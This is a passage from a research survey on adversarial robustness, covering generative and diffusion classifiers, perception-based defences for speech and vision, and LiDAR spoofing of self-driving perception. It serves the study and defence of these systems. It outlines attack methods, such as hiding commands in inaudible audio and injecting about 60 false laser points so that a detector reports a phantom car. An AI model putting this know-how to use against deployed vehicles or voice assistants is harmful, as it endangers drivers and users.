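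Latent Descent needed a median change of 2.7 to fool plain ABS. A general attack that estimates gradients numerically needed only 2.4, and using the best attack for each picture lowered the median to 2.3. Because the general attack beat Latent Descent, which was designed for ABS, a better purpose-built attack is probably possible.

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) presents an attack that lets the search finish, takes five steps backwards from the best code, then runs those steps forwards again. The attack can compute the gradient through five steps, but computing it through hundreds would be impractical. In a test on telling 3s from 5s, using only 100 pictures, it fooled their version of ABS with changes 21% to 27% smaller than Latent Descent needed. Chen and colleagues still judged ABS about as robust as adversarial training.

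They also found that better drawing can weaken the defence. The network for 3s could not draw a convincing 5 from codes of 8 numbers but sometimes could from codes of 32, and the average change needed to fool the classifier fell from 4.85 to 3.90 (on a brightness scale twice as wide as Schott's). Chen and colleagues use the term "holes" for codes that make a network draw something outside its class. Allowing only codes similar to those of real training pictures didn't help significantly.

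This makes ABS difficult to apply to harder images. A network for dogs needs a flexible code to generate dogs of every breed and pose, but a code that flexible may also let it generate a cat.

### Why a nearly perfect model can miss an attack

One might still hope that a generative model close enough to the truth would expose altered inputs by giving them a low probability. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that this can fail. Their counterexample works as follows with specific numbers. Inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions, and two classes are equally common:

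- Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell, between 1 and 1.1 from the centre. One member in 10,000 lies closer in, inside the inner ball of radius 1.
- Nearly all of class B lies between 2 and 3 from the centre. One member in a million lies inside the inner ball.

A point in the inner ball is therefore 100 times more likely to be an A.

Suppose a model describes class B perfectly but spreads class A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner ball contains only $1.1^{-1000}$ of that volume, or about $4 \times 10^{-42}$. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to an A in the inner ball and labels every point there B. On ordinary data, this causes about one error in 20,000 inputs, and the model scores as almost perfect on standard measures of the difference between two distributions.

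An attacker can move nearly any member of A inwards by at most 0.1 and make the model classify it as B with complete confidence, though the right answer is still A. The model also gives the altered point a much higher probability than the original, so a check for improbable inputs accepts it.

The proof rules out a general guarantee. The problem comes from the geometry of the data rather than from any particular training method, and the proof doesn't show that photographs have this geometry.

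### From digits to photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then tested flow models, invertible networks that compute an exact probability for each picture. Their models correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST digits but at most 84.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

Training a generative model hardly rewards it for getting the class right, which is part of the difficulty. The training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the training pictures, which is equivalent to compressing them well. A CIFAR-10 picture takes about 3.5 bits for each of its 3,072 numbers, or more than 10,000 bits in total. Knowing which of ten classes it belongs to can save at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ of those bits. A flow model trained only to maximize probability classified 56.8% of the pictures correctly, and adding an ordinary classification loss raised this to 83.2%.

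For the same reason, a picture with the wrong label doesn't look improbable. A model assigns 99.999% probability to a label if the picture is about a million times more probable under that class than under the others, and that factor is tiny compared with the differences in probability between one ordinary picture and another.

The team next added a check that rejects improbable pictures, and attacked the classifier and the check together. A gradient-based attack got past both on at most 17% of MNIST digits and 6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The boundary attack, which uses only the system's outputs, starts from a real picture of another class and moves towards the target picture while the system still accepts the wrong label. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture but on none of the MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 check was already strict enough to reject about a fifth of genuine pictures.

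To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of pictures from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the probability dropped sharply midway between the two pictures, and the check accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend of every pair, and the model rated the blends as slightly more probable on average than real pictures. An attacker can therefore change a ship gradually into a horse without the check rejecting any picture along the way.

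Knowing the digit in an MNIST image largely determines the picture, because most of the remaining pixels are black, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't determine the cat's pose, its surroundings or the light. To test this explanation, the team replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to recognise, and the flow model classified 98% of them correctly, but its probabilities for blended pictures now failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. The model now had to model the photograph as well as the digit, and most of what it modelled was irrelevant to the label.

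### Extending the method to harder pictures

ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. In 2020, An Ju and David Wagner proposed an extension, E-ABS, whose training discourages each class's network from reconstructing images of other classes well. They reported that E-ABS was more robust than both ABS and adversarial training on street photographs of house numbers and on a set of road signs. Both datasets are harder than MNIST, but digits and signs still have fairly fixed shapes.

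For less regular pictures, Ju's doctoral thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, identifies two obstacles. The first, which Chen and colleagues also found, is that a network can draw pictures outside its class. The second is measuring whether a drawing resembles the input. Pixel distance works badly on fine texture. If a pattern alternates between black and white pixels, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible, although a person would hardly notice. The thesis presents a similarity measure that works much better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, if such a measure relies on a learned network, an attacker can try to fool that network too.

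A separate network for every class also becomes impractical when there are many classes. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, trained a single generator that takes the class as an input. To classify a picture, their program searches, for each class, for the code from which the generator produces the closest match to the picture, using 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts. With ten classes, classifying one picture still takes 20,000 steps, and the number grows in proportion to the number of classes.

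They argue that the design doesn't hide its gradient, because the picture appears directly in the distance $\|G(z,c) - x\|$. An attacker can hold the code fixed and push the picture away from the right drawing. The argument holds if the search has found the best code, since a small change in that code then has no first-order effect on the score.

| Data set | Method | No attack | Projected gradient descent, pixel limit 0.3 |
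|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Generator inversion | 97.5% | 85.8% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | not given | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | Generator inversion | 84.5% | 36.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial training | not given | 71.7% |

The method did much better against attackers who had to build their attack on a substitute network, but those results matter less because the attacker is assumed to know the defence. The white-box tests used only gradient attacks, so 36.9% may be too high, given Fetaya's results with the boundary attack.

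### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, draw much more convincing photographs than autoencoders do. Training adds random noise to pictures and teaches a network to predict that noise, given the class. To turn such a network into a classifier, a program adds noise to the input, asks the network to predict the noise under each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest average error:

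$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\, w_t\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 \,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\varepsilon$ added at level $t$, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. With suitable weights, this error gives a bound on $p(x \mid c)$, so the method still uses Bayes' rule, with a better learned model.

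In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) noted that robustness on MNIST had not carried over to CIFAR-10. Their classifiers, which belong to the same family as diffusion models, were the most accurate generative classifiers yet on CIFAR-10 but remained vulnerable to adversarial examples.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result. Its method first adjusts the input slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model, then classifies it by the error above. Under adaptive attacks with the usual pixel limit of 8/255, it kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 75.28% of the best network in Bunzel's catalogue. It was not trained on any attack, so it should depend less on one choice of perturbation set.

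The evaluation used 512 test pictures, so the statistical uncertainty alone is nearly two points either way. The attacks may also have been too weak, because each step of an attack has to repeat the whole classification, which runs a large network many times, at many noise levels and for every class. An independent attack would be more informative than a higher score.

A proof avoids this difficulty. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), much of the same team proved that a diffusion classifier's scores can't change abruptly when the picture changes, partly because the scores average over noise. Using randomised smoothing, they certified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers alters each by less than 1% of the brightness range, so the certificate covers much smaller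 changes than the 8/255 attack makes.

Other work has tested generative classifiers without an attacker and found a different kind of robustness. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers and compared them with people. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the model Imagen classified it by shape 99% of the time, the highest rate among the classifiers compared and close to the human rate. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture was also near the human level. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found that generative classifiers relied less on misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. Both results suggest that having to account for the whole picture makes a classifier less likely to rely on one faint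 pattern.

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* also reports useful accuracy on ImageNet with a generative classifier, so low clean accuracy is no longer the main objection to this approach. But all of these systems learned from data how pictures arise, and nobody can inspect a diffusion model to check that what it learned about ships excludes pictures of horses.

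### Stating which causes an attacker can change

People can state more of the domain model by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang, Zhang and Li divided the causes of an input $X$ into three: the class $Y$, the things an attacker can manipulate $M$, and everything else $Z$. For a photographed digit, $M$ might be its position in the picture and $Z$ the handwriting. The classifier considers all possible values of $M$ and $Z$:

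$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y) \int\!\!\int p(x \mid y, z, m)\, p(z)\, p(m)\; dz\, dm$$

If an attacker shifts a 7 sideways, the model can attribute the change to $M$ and keep its estimate of $Y$ unchanged. During training, $M$ has a fixed neutral value for unaltered pictures, while a network infers it for altered ones, so the system learns to separate the effects of manipulation from those of handwriting. The system can also adapt to unlabelled altered inputs after deployment. Zhang and colleagues found it more robust than ordinary networks to manipulations not included in its training, for example when they trained on shifts in one direction and tested on shifts in another.

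The graph also clarifies what counts as an adversarial example. Suppose a hospital predicts whether a patient has a lung disease. The disease causes a cough, and smoking causes the disease. Suppressing the cough with medicine changes an effect of the disease and leaves the right diagnosis the same. But making the patient smoke for ten years may change the right diagnosis, so a different output would not be an error.

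But a graph has to include the right variables. Falsifying the patient's smoking record doesn't affect the lungs, so the graph needs separate nodes for smoking and for the record of it. Similarly, if $M$ covers only a road sign's position and lighting, the model has to attribute a sticker to an odd style of sign or to another class.

In this method, people specified the graph and decided what belongs in $M$, and neural networks learned how each cause affects the picture. An engineer can check the graph's arrows but not the learned functions, and an adaptive attacker can look for errors in those functions.

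### Comparing the picture with a solid object

Three-dimensional models add explicit knowledge of geometry. The same car looks different from the front and the side, but projective geometry determines how each view follows from the car's shape and pose. Adam Kortylewski and colleagues have built several vision systems on this principle.

In *NeMo* (2021), Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille represent an object as a mesh, a surface made of connected points. Each point stores the features that a neural network usually detects there, such as the edge of a headlight. To analyse a picture, the program extracts its features with the same network, projects the mesh onto the picture in a trial pose, and compares the two sets of features. It then adjusts the pose by gradient descent to improve the match. Because it compares features rather than pixels, the program doesn't have to reproduce the colour of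 a car's paint, which avoids some of the trouble that Fetaya and colleagues found with photographs.

NeMo estimates the pose of an object whose class is known, and it works well even with a plain box in place of a detailed mesh. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to classification, with one 3D model per class. Both did better than ordinary networks on partly hidden objects, but natural obstructions are an easier test than adversarial attacks.

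People supply the geometry, a rough shape and training pictures labelled with the object's pose. Training produces the features at each point and the network that extracts them from a new picture.

Some of these systems can also disregard part of a picture. Kortylewski's compositional networks, which use flat arrangements of parts instead of solid shapes, explain each patch either as part of the object or as something in front of it. A simplified calculation shows why this helps against stickers. Suppose a sign covers 100 patches, and each patch adds 1 to a class's score if it looks right for that class and 0 otherwise. A clean stop sign scores 95 as a stop sign and 30 as a speed-limit sign. A sticker over $k$ patches can lower the first score by at most $k$ and raise the second by at most $k$, so the answer stays right as long as

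$$95 - k > 30 + k$$

The attacker therefore has to cover at least 33 patches, about a third of the sign.

In *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020), Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues tested compositional networks against conspicuous patches on German road signs and on photographs of objects such as cars. The compositional networks resisted the patches much better than adversarially trained networks did, even though they had not been trained on patches. At first the compositional networks confused signs that differ only in small details, and the researchers had to train the parts further to correct this.

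The attackers in that test could only observe outputs. The calculation for the stop sign also assumes that each patch's score depends on that patch alone. In a deep network, each feature usually depends on a much larger area of the picture, so a sticker can change the features of patches it doesn't touch. An attacker who knows the feature network can design faint noise or a sticker to produce features that are likely under the speed-limit model. If those features appear in the right places, a correct model of the geometry won't reveal the change.

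## Can models of human sight and hearing make machines harder to fool?

A generative classifier has to account for everything in its input, including details that no person would notice. People recognise words and road signs without those details. So if an attack has to go unnoticed by people, the defender can use a model of human perception to identify which parts of the input the machine should ignore. Any change that still affects the machine would then be one a person could notice.

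This restricts only attackers who need to hide. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign were in plain view.

### Removing sound that people can't hear

The quietest level at which people can hear a sound, called the hearing threshold, depends on the sound's pitch. In a quiet room, a 100 Hz hum has to be roughly 25 decibels stronger than a 1,000 Hz tone to be heard. A loud tone also raises the threshold for other tones of similar pitch (frequency masking). After a loud sound ends, the ear takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, during which people can't hear faint sounds of the same pitch (temporal masking).

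MP3 encoders use the thresholds of human hearing to decide what to discard. Attackers have used them to hide commands in noise that people can't hear but that changes a speech recogniser's transcription. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on the same thresholds. Schönherr had earlier helped to develop one of these attacks.

Their program splits a recording into short time slices and computes the strength of each frequency in each slice. It then deletes whatever falls below the threshold:

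$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S(n,k)| \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S(n,k)$ is the sound at frequency $k$ in slice $n$, $T(n,k)$ is what remains of it after filtering, and $H(n,k)$ is the hearing threshold, including the effect of masking. The defender chooses $\Phi$. At $\Phi = 0$ the filter removes only what people can't hear, and at $\Phi = 12$ it also removes sounds up to 12 decibels above the threshold. A second filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz, since the human voice lies roughly between 300 and 5,000 Hz.

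Eisenhofer and colleagues applied both filters to Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recogniser, and retrained it from scratch on filtered recordings. They measured the word error rate, the number of words the recogniser replaces, adds or drops, as a share of the words spoken. Unmodified Kaldi had a rate of 5.90%. Restricting the frequencies alone lowered this to 5.55%, and adding the hearing filter at $\Phi = 0$ raised it to 6.10%.

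The unmodified Kaldi recogniser's error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered recordings, so it had been using sound that people can't hear.

### Making attacks audible

Dompteur is meant to force any successful attack to be clearly audible, not to prevent attacks altogether. Its threat model puts no limit on the added noise, because an attacker who can play any sound could always just play the spoken command.

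In the test, the attacker knew the whole system and wanted it to transcribe unrelated five-second recordings as "send secret financial report". The older hiding attack failed every time because the filter deleted the sound it relied on. The adaptive attack computes its gradient through both filters and ignores any sound they would delete. The table shows how many of 50 attacks produced exactly the intended sentence, and how strong the original speech was relative to the added noise. At 0 decibels the two have equal energy, and negative values mean the noise is stronger.

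| Recogniser and attack | Attacks that worked | Speech relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no attempt to hide the noise | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, noise hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 0$ | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 6$ | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 9$ | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 12$ | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 14$ | 0 | |

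The paper's main claim is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels more noise. That figure is the difference between the second row and the row for $\Phi = 12$, where only two attacks succeeded. At the true limits of hearing, all 50 attacks succeeded, and they needed only 2.4 decibels more noise than an unhidden attack on ordinary Kaldi.

Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting sound that people can hear. This reduces accuracy. At $\Phi = 14$, the word error rate on normal speech is 7.83%, about a third higher than Kaldi's. It also means that the model of hearing doesn't determine the best setting, so the defender has to find it by trying attacks.

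Narrowing the frequency band did little to make attacks louder. With the hearing filter switched off, the attacker moved the noise into the remaining band at about the same strength, although fewer attacks worked when the band ended at 3,000 Hz. *AudioFool* (2023) similarly notes that an attacker who knows the filter's band can restrict the search to it from the start.

To find out what people notice, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 listeners online. Each rated the sound quality of several versions of a recording from 0 to 100, including the original, a deliberately ruined version, and attacks on Kaldi and on Dompteur at three settings. Which version people heard explained about three-quarters of the variation in their ratings, and the researchers conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly audible. That statistic covers all the versions, so the original and the ruined version account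 for part of it. Listeners also rated only sound quality, so the test doesn't show whether they would suspect an attack or might take the noise for a bad connection.

Somebody also has to be listening. A noisy command to a voice assistant in an empty house is as good as a silent one.

The filter has a theoretical gap too, because it removes faint sounds but not faint changes to loud ones. People rarely notice a loudness change of less than about 1 decibel, which alters a sound's amplitude by about 12%. In speech, a change of that size amounts to adding noise about 18 decibels weaker than the speech. The cleanest attack on speech at $\Phi = 0$ added noise only 10.6 decibels weaker, so nobody has yet shown that an attack can exploit this gap.

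Attackers can also use a better model of hearing than the defender does. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) presents an attack that uses a more detailed hearing model than earlier attacks did. If the defender's thresholds are too low in some part of the sound, an attacker with a better model can add noise there that people can't hear but the filter keeps.

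Other defences learn what normal sound is like. *AudioPure*, described in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), uses a diffusion model to clean up each recording before recognition. Systems that combine several senses still need protection from attacks on sound. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that changing only the audio fooled systems that process sound, video and text in up to 96% of attempts.

### Copying the first stage of vision

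For images, researchers have tried copying the human visual system, because there is no comparable table of what people can't see in a photograph. The best-understood part of that system is the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 image classifiers on how well each one's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 neurons in monkey V1, and on accuracy under very weak attacks. The two measures were strongly correlated ($r = 0.85$), so they replaced the first layers of an ordinary network with a simulation of V1, called the VOneBlock, and trained the remaining layers as usual. They call the result a VOneNet.

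The VOneBlock works in three steps. It first applies 512 fixed filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one small part of the picture. For vertical stripes, a simplified version of such a filter is

$$g(u,v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u + \varphi)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the filter's centre, $\sigma$ sets its size, $f$ the number of stripes per unit of distance, and $\varphi$ where the stripes fall. The program draws these settings at random from ranges that neuroscientists measured in V1, and training never changes them.

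The second step imitates two types of neuron. A simple cell passes on a filter's response if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its output depends on exactly where the stripes in the image fall. A complex cell combines the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Since $\cos^2 a + \sin^2 a = 1$, its output stays about the same when the stripes in the image shift slightly.

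Real neurons also respond differently each time they get the same input. The third step imitates this by adding random noise with a variance equal to the unit's activity. The average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, which is larger than the signal. Later layers can still recognise the picture because they combine many units.

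The VOneBlock counts as a stated model because someone could write it down without seeing the training pictures. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a different approach, in which a network trains on photographs and on recordings from monkey V1 at the same time, so it learns its model of the cortex from data.

Dapello and colleagues tested their design on ImageNet photographs. The attack column averages several attacks.

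| Network | No attack | Weak attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The VOneNet was nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network and lost much less accuracy on clean pictures. But the attacks were very weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. They barely tested the adversarially trained network, which had been trained against changes of 4/255.

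### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues then trained new versions of the network, each with one part of the VOneBlock removed or changed.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Effect on accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No random noise | −30.6 points |
| No complex cells | −4.5 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 |
| No filters for coarse stripes | −1.6 |
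| Filter settings drawn evenly, ignoring how common each is in V1 | +0.4 |

The whole VOneBlock raised accuracy under attack by 34.7 points, and removing the noise took away 30.6 of them. But adding the same noise to an ordinary network gave less than half of the VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and corruptions, so the noise works much better together with the filters.

Noise can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because the gradient changes at random each time the attacker computes it. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and Dapello and colleagues averaged ten at each step. They also switched the noise off during the attack, and the network kept more than half of its gain, so training with noise had evidently made the later layers more robust as well.

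The evidence that resemblance to the brain causes the robustness is weaker. Drawing the filter settings evenly made no measurable difference under attack. Dapello and colleagues also acknowledge that the versions with and without noise predict V1 activity about equally well, even though one is far more robust. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) takes the opposite view.

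*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a small network and the usual limit of 8/255. Projected gradient descent reduced the VOneBlock network to 9.5% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing, while an adversarially trained network kept 31.5%. Without noise, the VOneBlock network kept 0.9%.

Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, the VOneBlock scored 27.6%, slightly ahead of adversarial training at 26.2%. But the VOneBlock's 9.5% under projected gradient descent is the better measure of its robustness, because that attack was stronger against it.

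Su and Kempe also replaced the VOneBlock with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical operation that splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and angles without using any brain measurements. With ordinary random noise added, this network kept 20.7% accuracy under the same attack. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 56.3%, compared with the VOneBlock's 58.7%. More noise raised accuracy under attack to 24.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 46.1%. The wavelets also needed the noise, since accuracy under attack was close to zero without it.

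The result favours a stated front end over a fully learned one, but it doesn't favour copying V1.

### Blur at the edge of vision

Human sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) note in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that the finest detail people can resolve is about a hundred times coarser at the edge of the visual field than at the centre. A foveated defence imitates this by keeping the picture sharp around one point and blurring it more with distance from that point. Blurring seems promising because it averages away fine speckle.

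But an attacker who knows about the blur can use coarser speckle. The earlier classifier adds up 3,072 numbers with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker could move its score by 0.92 with changes of 0.03. Suppose a filter first replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average, separately for each colour, so that only the 192 block averages affect the score. If the signs of the weights within each block are random, they partly cancel, and the best attack moves the score by only about 0.18.

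That holds only if the classifier keeps its old weights. Training on blurred pictures pushes all 16 weights in a block in the same direction, because the classifier receives the same number at all 16 positions. If the weights in each block end up with the same sign, shifting whole blocks by 0.03 moves the score by 0.92 again.

The VOneNet experiments don't support discarding fine detail. Removing the filters for fine stripes lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.7 points, so the network may simply have become worse at recognising pictures.

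A defender can also classify the picture several times, moving the sharp region each time, and take a vote. The attacker then has to find one change that works for most of those positions, much as Eykholt and colleagues optimised one sticker pattern for many views.

### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their classifier more loosely on the eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees the same object at different levels of sharpness. The classifier receives four copies of each CIFAR-10 picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The researchers call their choice of resolutions arbitrary, so the design isn't a model of vision based on measurements.

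They also noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's top class from "dog" to "car", earlier layers often still score "dog" highest. So they combine the scores from several layers, using a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is a middle-ranking one, such as the third-highest among the layers, so one badly fooled layer can't determine the result.

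Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and about 78% with some. The higher figure would have exceeded the best published result. Attacks that changed a picture to make their classifier assign it to another class also tended to add features of that class that people could recognise. They hypothesised that a classifier with this property will also be robust.

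Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the reported robustness came largely from useless gradients. The random changes to the input made the loss jump up and down, and CrossMax made it harder still for an attack to find its way. They therefore built their attack in stages, testing each on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with the limit of 8/255:

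| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack on a copy with simple averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, their best attacks reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%.

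The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong because its attack could exceed the limit on changes. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and argued that the defence keeps some robustness when attackers stay within it. Zhang and colleagues credit Fort with finding the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

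An accuracy of 11% is better than an ordinary network's 0% but far below the original claim. Zhang and colleagues tested the released code, which doesn't include adversarial training, so they didn't test the claim of 78%. They did show that attacks can look meaningful to people even when the defence is weak. Human-looking errors therefore don't prove that a defence based on perception is robust.

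### Models of the cortex on unfamiliar pictures

A model of the visual system would have to stay accurate on the strange pictures that attackers make. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested how well models of the cortex do this, using recordings from V4, a later visual area, in three monkeys. The monkeys had seen natural-looking pictures, made by pasting objects onto natural backgrounds, and computer-generated abstract patterns. For each of 38 image networks, Ren and Bashivan used only the natural-looking pictures to fit a formula that predicts a neuron's response from the network's activity.

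With one typical network, the predictions were good (a correlation above 0.6) at 85% of the recording sites for new natural-looking pictures, but at only 38% for the abstract patterns. Fitting the formula to the patterns instead gave good predictions for patterns but almost no good ones for natural-looking pictures. Networks with adversarial training often did better on the unfamiliar pictures, though the most robust networks weren't reliably the best.

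These tests measured how well learned networks predict the responses of neurons. They did not measure accuracy under attack or test the fixed filters of the VOneBlock. Still, they suggest that a model's good match to the brain on everyday photographs is weak evidence that it will match the brain on pictures an attacker designs. Even on ordinary test pictures, the VOneBlock explained only about 38% of the variation in V1 responses.

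### People can be swayed too

All these defences treat human perception as the standard that machines should meet. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people are immune to adversarial examples. They matched the networks' first processing step to that of the human eye, then made alterations that fool many networks. The alterations influenced what people reported seeing when they had little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that altered images sway people's choices.

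An influence of this kind can be real but small. Suppose 1,000 viewers each choose between two labels, and an alteration moves the split from 50:50 to 55:45. That shift is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the alteration has changed the answer of only about one viewer in twenty. A machine swayed only as much as those viewers would be much harder to fool than an ordinary network, which fails on nearly every attacked picture.

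People given more time to look may correct a mistaken first impression, so their considered judgement is a better standard than their first glance. A simulation of V1 covers only an early stage of the brain's visual processing, and making its stripe detectors and noise more accurate won't add the later stages.

Elsayed's method also shows that an attacker can use a model of the eye to choose changes that affect both people and machines. Defences like Dompteur rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. For a road sign, that person may be a driver with half a second to look, and an alteration that misleads both the car and the driver would go unnoticed.

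## Can physical law expose a false sensor reading?

A defence based on human senses can't protect a sensor whose readings nobody sees or hears. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and software uses its readings directly to make braking and steering decisions. Since nobody looks at these readings, an attacker doesn't need to make false ones subtle. But they must still resemble readings that light could have produced, and the defender can test this using exact physical laws.

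### A car made of 60 points

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo arrives after a time $\Delta t$, the distance to whatever reflected it is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 40 billionths of a second means an object 6 metres away. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions and outputs a point cloud, a list of the places where pulses hit something. An object detector, usually a neural network, then draws boxes around the vehicles in it.

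In a LiDAR spoofing attack, the attacker sends a laser pulse that arrives exactly when an echo from an object at a chosen empty spot would, so the LiDAR records a point there. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports reliably adding up to 200 false points this way. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but an earlier attack made a detector report a car at that distance with only 60.

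A detector has to recognise real cars even when they return few laser points. Laser pulses spread out with distance, so a car 30 metres away returns about 1/25 as many points as one 6 metres away, or roughly 80 instead of 2,000. A car mostly hidden behind a van also returns very few. Detectors learn to accept such sparse cars, but they don't learn that a car should be sparse only when it is far away or mostly hidden.

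Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by taking the points of 100 partly hidden cars from recorded scans and moving them to a spot just in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. They did the same with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. Three detectors of different designs reported every moved car, nearly always with less than a 10% change in confidence.

Both kinds of moved car break a law of occlusion, the blocking of light by solid objects. If only part of a car is visible, something in front of it must be hiding the rest. A car's surface also blocks light, so pulses can't pass between its visible points and hit the road behind it.

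An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the detector. The attack fooled each of the three detectors over 80% of the time when it used more than 60 false points. The researchers used a computer to add almost all of these points to recorded scans, and produced only two of the patterns with a real laser under fine control.

As two of the detectors became more accurate through training on ordinary data, the attack succeeded more often. A data-driven defense, adding fake cars to the training scans, lowered the attack's success from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other, but their performance on hard-to-see real cars fell by more than 10%. The detectors seem to have become less likely to detect any car that appears sparse in a scan, including real ones.

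### Did light pass through the car?

Sun and colleagues turned the two laws into a consistency check called CARLO, which uses two measurements to examine each box the detector draws.

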